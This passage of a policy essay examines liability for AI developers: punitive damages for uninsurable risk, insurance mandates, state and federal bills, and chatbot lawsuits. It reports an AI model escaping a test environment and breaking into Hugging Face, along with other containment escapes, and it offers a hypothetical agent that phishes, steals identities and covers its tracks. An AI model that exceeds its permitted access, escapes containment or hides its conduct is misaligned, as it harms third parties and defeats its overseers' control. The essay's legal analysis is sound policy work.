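A developer that took reasonable care has shown neither the malice nor the recklessness that courts usually require for punitive damages. Weil argues that this requirement makes no sense if the purpose is deterrence, because compensatory damages can be too low whatever the defendant was thinking. Polinsky and Shavell's argument supports the same conclusion, but courts have not adopted it. Weil told AXRP that he doesn't expect courts to accept his argument either, since many people see punitive damages as a way to condemn bad behavior. According to *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, there is also no precedent for basing punitive damages on unrealized risks, and courts have no way to make an exception for AI alone, though a legislature could.

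The US Constitution is harder to change. The Supreme Court has held that grossly excessive punitive damages violate due process. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), it struck down a $2 million punitive award to a man whose new car had been repainted, an injury worth $4,000. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), it rejected $145 million in punitive damages on top of $1 million in compensatory damages, and said few awards above a single-digit ratio of punitive to compensatory damages would be constitutional. Weil's patients would receive punitive damages of 200 times their compensatory damages, or 800 times if CT means harm expected in advance. At nine to one, they would receive $90 million in total, less than 5% of the $2 billion.

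Weil's best precedent is probably *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993). TXO, an oil company, had made a baseless claim to another company's drilling rights, causing $19,000 in legal costs, and the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages. The lead opinion considered the much larger harm that the scheme would have done if it had succeeded. But TXO had intended that harm, and it would have fallen on the plaintiff. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court held that a jury may not punish a defendant for injuring people outside the lawsuit, and noted that its earlier cases on potential harm had concerned harm to the plaintiff. Almost all of the harm in N would fall on people outside the lawsuit.

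Weil thinks a statute might satisfy the Court because it would warn companies of the penalty in advance. That would help with *Gore*, which was partly about fair notice, but less with *Philip Morris*, where the Court also worried that a defendant can't defend itself against the claims of people who are not in court.

### Charging for the risk in advance

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, raises four objections to Weil's punitive damages. They would require a major change to all of tort law and might be unconstitutional. The smaller harms that accompany uninsurable risks may be hard to find. Courts' estimates would be erratic and leave out much of what experts know. The awards would also be so unclear a signal to developers that they might prefer to spend money on lawyers rather than safety. A statute limited to AI would answer part of the first objection, but the others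 remain serious.

Trout would have the government charge developers a fee before each large training run and, in return, act as insurer of last resort for disasters. The government would estimate how bad various disasters would be and survey experts, including developers, on how likely they are. Respondents would also predict each other's answers, and would earn more for giving answers that proved more common than predicted. In theory, this makes honesty the best strategy as long as respondents expect most others to be honest. The government could ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee, which would remove the incentive for developers to understate their own risk. Trout would spend some of the fees on matching developers' contributions to safety research, with larger matches for projects that attract more contributors.

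This scheme's great advantage is that developers pay whether or not a near miss happens. But Trout recommends basing the fee on the computing used in training, and his sample survey question describes the model only by its size. Careful and careless developers might then pay the same, which is Weil's objection to a tax. Trout mentions individualized fees, which could fix this if the experts knew enough about each developer. He also acknowledges that the survey method needs more testing and that no government could pay for an existential catastrophe.

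### Compulsory insurance

Weil himself would make developers pay earlier by requiring them to carry liability insurance, with coverage set by the worst harm a system could plausibly do. A system that could attack a power grid would need far more coverage than one that could only summarize documents. The insurer would base the premium on how likely the harm was, so a safer system would cost less to insure.

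Requiring insurance helps most with companies whose assets are small relative to the harm they could cause. Suppose a start-up worth $50 million wants to deploy a system with a 0.1% chance of doing $5 billion of harm. The expected harm is $5 million, but the start-up can lose only what it owns, so its expected loss is $50,000. If it has to buy $5 billion of coverage, it must pay a premium of at least $5 million before any harm occurs.

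Weil said on the AXRP podcast in 2024 that, as he understood it, the largest insurance policies were around $10 billion, though his paper had assumed a limit of $1 trillion. He would start with a low limit and let developers show that they could buy more coverage. If a company obtained a $100 billion policy, compensatory damages would cover harms up to that amount, and punitive damages would cover the risk of larger harms.

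Weil also objects to the Price-Anderson Act's cap on nuclear operators' liability. He argues that a cap makes sense only if the main purpose of liability is to compensate victims. If the purpose is to prevent catastrophes, the cap removes the incentive where it matters most. Trout points out that the government's fees for indemnifying nuclear operators depended only on a plant's maximum power output, so operators got no discount for running a plant more safely.

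Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that broad strict liability would duplicate coverage and raise the total cost of insurance. Potential victims could be worse off if the increase exceeded the value of the added safety. This argument is stronger for everyday injuries than for catastrophes, which few people can insure themselves against.

A bigger problem is that insurers may not sell the insurance. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that state regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI from corporate policies. More than 60 insurers filed for such exclusions in 2026, although AIG, one of the largest, said it had no current plans to use its own exclusions. A few specialist firms cover AI. Armilla offers up to $25 million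 per customer, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company offers up to $50 million. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of coverage, which is 3% of Weil's lower threshold.

Insurers stay away partly because a flaw in one popular model could cause thousands of claims at once, and partly because they can't check how their customers use AI. Developers also restrict access to some of their most capable models, so underwriters can't test them. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a federal backstop for catastrophic losses above what the industry can absorb. Unless the government charged for the backstop according to risk, it would weaken deterrence much as the Price-Anderson cap does.

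Insurers may also be less cautious than Weil hopes. CSIS cites a 2025 study by the law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff, who found that cyber insurers had competed on price and breadth of coverage and had done little to make their customers more secure. The insurers had also routinely reimbursed ransom payments, which arguably helped finance more attacks.

If a state required $10 billion of coverage today, the largest developers might meet the requirement with their investors' money, which Weil would allow. Most start-ups could not, no matter how safe their systems were.

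## Getting the rules into law and keeping them there

Weil prefers statutes to court rulings because a court has to wait for a case, and by then the developer has already released its system. But the statutes he wants would make it easier to sue, and he told AXRP in 2024 that such laws "almost never happen". In the United States, tort reform usually limits liability, often after complaints that insurance has become too expensive. The main exceptions he gave were the wrongful-death and survival statutes, which let families and estates sue. Courts have been more even-handed. Some have adopted market-share liability, which lets victims who can't tell whose product hurt them collect from each maker according to its share of sales.

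Weil would still have plaintiffs make his arguments to judges, because acceptance in one state would be valuable and even a defeat might draw legislators' attention. Some of the state legislators he had spoken to were afraid to oppose the technology lobby. He hoped AI liability would not be treated as ordinary tort reform. If lawmakers became alarmed enough to consider banning or pausing large models, making developers pay for harm would look moderate, and he wanted to have a proposal ready by then.

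### California and Rhode Island

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or cyberattacks doing $500 million of damage. The state's attorney general could have sued violators for damages and a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training for a first violation. The policy writer Dean Ball, in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, called SB 1047 a tort liability bill but not a strict liability one.

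The bill was much weaker than Weil's proposal. A developer that had taken reasonable care would have complied with it, and the penalty depended on the cost of the model instead of the harm it might cause. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, the penalty for a first violation could not have exceeded $10 million. In Weil's drug-trial example, the developer owes $2 billion in punitive damages.

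Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting that it covered models based on their size and cost without considering how people used them. The veto left Californians with ordinary tort law. Newsom also convened a working group on frontier AI, and Weil and Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI commented on its draft report in April 2025.

The California working group had suggested that insurance could make companies take account of the harm they do to others. In *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), Weil and Arnold replied that insurance probably won't work without liability, because a company that never expects to pay damages has no liability to insure. Forcing it to buy a policy doesn't help, since a liability insurer pays only what its customer owes. If a law made a developer immune from suit, an insurer could sell it $10 billion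 of coverage for almost nothing, however dangerous its systems were.

Weil and Arnold also thought the group expected too much from transparency. The group had argued that independent risk assessments could have changed the incentives of fossil fuel companies. Weil and Arnold answered that the science of climate change had been reasonably clear for decades, and that this had not been nearly enough. The group also cited an estimate that cutting emissions would cost only 1% of world output a year, but that figure depended on governments choosing the cheapest policies, such as a carbon price, and most have not. California's next major AI safety law, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, nevertheless relies mainly on transparency. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but gives people injured by AI no new right to sue.

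Weil had more influence on a bill in Rhode Island. In *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), he writes that he helped design the state's Senate Bill 358, and he gives an example of the legal gap it is meant to close. A user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent sends phishing emails, steals people's identities and covers its tracks, so even a careful user would not prevent or notice this. Under current law, the victims would have to name a precaution the developer should have taken, and they may not be able to.

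Under the bill, the victims would have to prove that the agent's conduct would be a tort if a human had done it, and that neither the user nor any company that modified the model had intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it. The developer would then be liable, however careful it had been. Some torts depend on a state of mind, which many people doubt software has. Courts would therefore presume that the agent had whatever state of mind they would infer from the same conduct in a human, though the developer could try to rebut this.

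This rule covers fraud and other financial harm, which the abnormally dangerous activity rule does not, and it excludes crimes that users intend. It resembles Ramakrishnan's behavioral malfunction doctrine, except that the developer could not escape liability by proving reasonable care. However, as people hear more about misbehaving agents, it becomes easier to argue that the user should have foreseen the misconduct. Victims might then be left with a claim against a user who can't pay.

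A small state's liability law would also have limited reach. Rhode Island has about 0.3% of the US population, so its bill would apply to about 0.3% of an AI system's victims if they were spread evenly across the country. The state could not easily make up the difference with punitive damages, because the Supreme Court held in *BMW v. Gore* that a state may not use them to change a company's lawful conduct in other states.

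### Federal preemption

Congress can override any state's liability law. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on a wide range of state AI regulations. Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, supported the moratorium. According to Weil, Frazier feared that conflicting state rules would hold back innovation and disadvantage smaller developers. He also thought it was too early to rely on tort law while norms about AI were still forming, and he doubted that judges and state governments had the expertise to apply it consistently.

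Weil answered that strict liability avoids the patchwork problem. A company may have to do fifty different things if states prescribe tests or disclosures, but under strict liability it has no such requirements to meet, and the same precautions reduce what it owes everywhere. Even negligence has the same basic elements in every state. This is a good answer for compensatory damages, but the rest of his program would create its own patchwork. If each state set its own insurance minimum, a start-up might be allowed to deploy its system in Texas but not in New York.

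Weil thinks Frazier's point about expertise favors liability. Regulators have to agree on the size of a risk before they can write sensible rules for it, while damages depend on the harm that occurs. This argument is convincing for ordinary accidents, but for uninsurable risks jurors would still have to settle the regulators' disagreement about how large the risk is.

Weil concedes there is a case for a single federal liability law, which Congress could coordinate with requirements for insurance and testing. He objected to a moratorium that would block state laws without replacing them, because he had little confidence that Congress would act. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

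Later proposals were narrower. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft from Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican. According to ArcaMax, it would have displaced only state laws "specifically regulating the development" of a model, not those on its use or deployment. The draft would probably have left ordinary negligence suits in place, since negligence law applies to everyone, but it might have displaced a state law making companies strictly liable for training dangerous models.

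In September 2026, Senate negotiators proposed a draft bill that would impose a federal duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws, as Stan reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). A duty of care usually means a negligence standard, so Congress could have replaced a strict state rule with a weaker federal one.

Congress can also displace tort law without saying so. Weil told AXRP that judges sometimes decide that a regulatory scheme conflicts with tort law, or that it was meant to cover the whole subject. He wants legislators to include a savings clause stating that the new law does not displace tort claims.

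### Safe harbors

A safe harbor protects a company from lawsuits if it meets certain requirements. Ball, who later helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, argued for something similar in early 2025. He thinks American innovation has often depended on limits to liability, and cites COVID vaccines, rocket launches and cell towers. Software has had similar protection in practice, partly because companies disclaim responsibility in their terms of service and partly because there is no settled standard for how careful a software developer must be. Ball doubts this protection will last for AI. Judges and legal scholars developed most of strict liability without a vote, and could extend it to AI the same way, so he advises the industry to look for a compromise.

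In one version, developers would accept a central regulator in exchange for immunity or a firm limit on damages. In another, companies or a standards body would define best practices, and following them would protect a developer from liability. A start-up with a better method could ignore the practices and rely on its insurance. Ball's most ambitious idea is for AI systems to negotiate a contract for each commercial use, with stricter terms for a hospital than for a florist. Taking part would shield developers from tort claims.

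A reader commented on Ball's essay that the main dispute is over injured people who have no contract with the developer. Ball says the contracts could provide for bystanders, but bystanders have nobody negotiating for them. Weil and Arnold would let developers, users and the companies between them divide liability by contract largely as they choose, except where a third party is harmed.

Weil and Arnold also warn against safe harbors. A company accused of negligence can already offer its compliance with best practices as evidence of reasonable care. If compliance were a complete defense, the company would have much less reason to take precautions beyond those practices, and nobody yet knows whether any set of practices is adequate. They add that it would be historically unusual to grant immunity in exchange for measures as light as transparency and outside verification. MultiState's *Who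 Pays When AI Causes Harm?* describes similar proposals considered in some states, which would protect companies that follow risk-management practices such as those published by NIST, the federal standards agency.

The best argument for safe harbors is that immunity should in principle encourage companies to be open about their practices, as the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) explains in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025). This addresses Ramakrishnan's worry that companies will avoid investigating dangers if plaintiffs can use the results against them. A narrower protection might be enough. Courts could exclude a company's voluntary safety tests from evidence while still holding it liable for harm, although this would deprive plaintiffs of some of their best evidence.

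Ball also doubts that liability does much about catastrophes. He thinks managers tend to avoid thinking about such extreme losses. He suggests that collective insurance like the nuclear industry's may be a long-term solution, though Weil rejects it as a model. If Ball is right about managers, the threat of punitive damages may not change their behavior either. An insurance premium would be harder to ignore because it comes due every year, so Weil's proposal depends even more on insurers' willingness to sell the coverage.

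### The bills in Congress

The Trump administration also says it prefers liability to new rules. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent telling Congress that safety is best guaranteed when "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". But Bessent was defending existing law, and Weil told Bloomberg that under that law an AI agent might do something criminal by human standards and leave nobody liable. The main federal hacking statute, for example, requires proof of intent.

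In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed the AI LEAD Act, which would let people sue over AI products on four grounds. PolicyRisk lists these as careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken express promise, and a product that was dangerous when sold. The standard for warnings is what a reasonably prudent person would have provided, according to Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, but liability for defective or unreasonably dangerous products is strict. Juries could infer a defect from some kinds of incident, which might help the woman in Weil's drug trial, but she could still lose if the developer had never sold the system. The four claims also concern harm that a product has caused, so they would not make a developer pay for a catastrophe it only risked.

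Two proposals from the fall of 2026 deal with AI agents. Graham reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (2026) that Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced a bill to make developers and operators civilly and criminally liable for hacking. Developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills, a standard close to negligence. Trahan's draft CLAIM Act is closer to Weil's view. Wu reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026) that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, and Stanciuc reports that it would apply even to developers that had taken reasonable care.

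The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Democratic Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, combines liability with regulation. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the bill would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. This seems to be a form of strict liability, and it would probably cover both the drug trial and the phishing agent.

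The draft addresses uninsurable risk through regulation. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies, and the Commerce Secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Unlike Weil's punitive damages, this does not depend on a near miss. But officials would have to recognize the danger, and Weil doubts that they know enough to do so reliably. Most of the measures would take effect only after 18 months. The draft would not preempt stronger state laws, so a state could add punitive damages for uninsurable risk.

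The European Union has already adopted a directive that, from December 2026, will make it easier for people to seek compensation for harm from defective commercial AI software, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). Like the AI LEAD Act, it covers harm that has already happened.

### Lawsuits over chatbots

Most of the best-known suits against AI companies concern people who used a chatbot. In *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a mother sued over the suicide of her teenage son. A federal court in Florida treated the chatbot as a product and let her product liability claim proceed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed that decision.

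By August 2026, OpenAI faced a dozen suits alleging harms that included wrongful death and mental distress. JD Supra's *Emerging Legal Challenges* describes one brought by the parents of a teenager who died in April 2025. They allege that the chatbot encouraged their son to harm himself and helped him draft a suicide note. They are suing under strict products liability and negligence over the chatbot's design and lack of warnings. Such cases test whether a chatbot is a product, what counts as a defect in its design, and whether a company is responsible when the immediate cause of death is the user's own act. A victory on design could matter beyond chatbots, because the woman in the drug trial would face some of the same questions.

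We can learn less from these suits about harm to third parties, where Weil thinks liability matters most. Users can switch to a competitor after a bad experience, which gives a company some reason to protect them. They have also agreed to terms of service. Neither applies to a stranger whose identity an AI agent steals. One exception is a suit by the estate of Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman whose son killed her in 2025 after ChatGPT allegedly reinforced his paranoid delusions. She was a third party, but a human killed her, so the case doesn't test liability for harm that an AI agent does itself.

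These cases also don't test damages for uninsurable risk. It is terrible when a chatbot encourages a suicidal teenager, but preventing that may do little to stop another system from building a bioweapon. Plaintiffs could win all these suits without giving developers much more reason to worry about catastrophes.

### Was the Hugging Face breach a near miss?

In July 2026, an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That breach is closer to the kind of accident Weil has in mind. Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reports that OpenAI then found other cases of its agents escaping containment, and that Anthropic disclosed breaches by its Claude models. More than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face incident.

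In October, Weil called for making companies liable for both their systems' conduct and catastrophic risks in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026). The Hugging Face breach raises both issues. Under current law, Hugging Face might be able to show that OpenAI's containment was careless. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that courts can sometimes infer fault from the circumstances, as when a self-driving car runs a red light. If OpenAI had been careful, the abnormally dangerous activity rule would not help Hugging Face, because the harm was not physical. A rule like Rhode Island's would probably help, since a human who broke into the same systems would have committed a tort.

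Whether the breach was a near miss depends on what else the agent could have done. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* argues that today's systems can hack into technology companies but are "not yet willing or able" to disable the entire Northeast power grid. Assuming Hugging Face was the only victim, and leaving aside how likely the breach was in advance, Weil's formula would give punitive damages of $1 million if a jury found a one in a million chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. At one in 1,000, it would give $1 billion. The breach was arguably a near miss because better containment, and agents that stay within their instructions, would make both this kind of accident and much worse ones less likely.

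The agent escaped during a test, which complicates the question of liability. Weil would apply strict liability to training as well as deployment, so he would probably not exempt testing. But liability for testing would strengthen Ramakrishnan's objection that liability discourages companies from investigating their own systems. A jury could limit this problem by estimating only the risk created by the test itself, not the risk of releasing the system. A developer that tested a dangerous model behind strong containment would then owe much less than one that had connected it to the internet.
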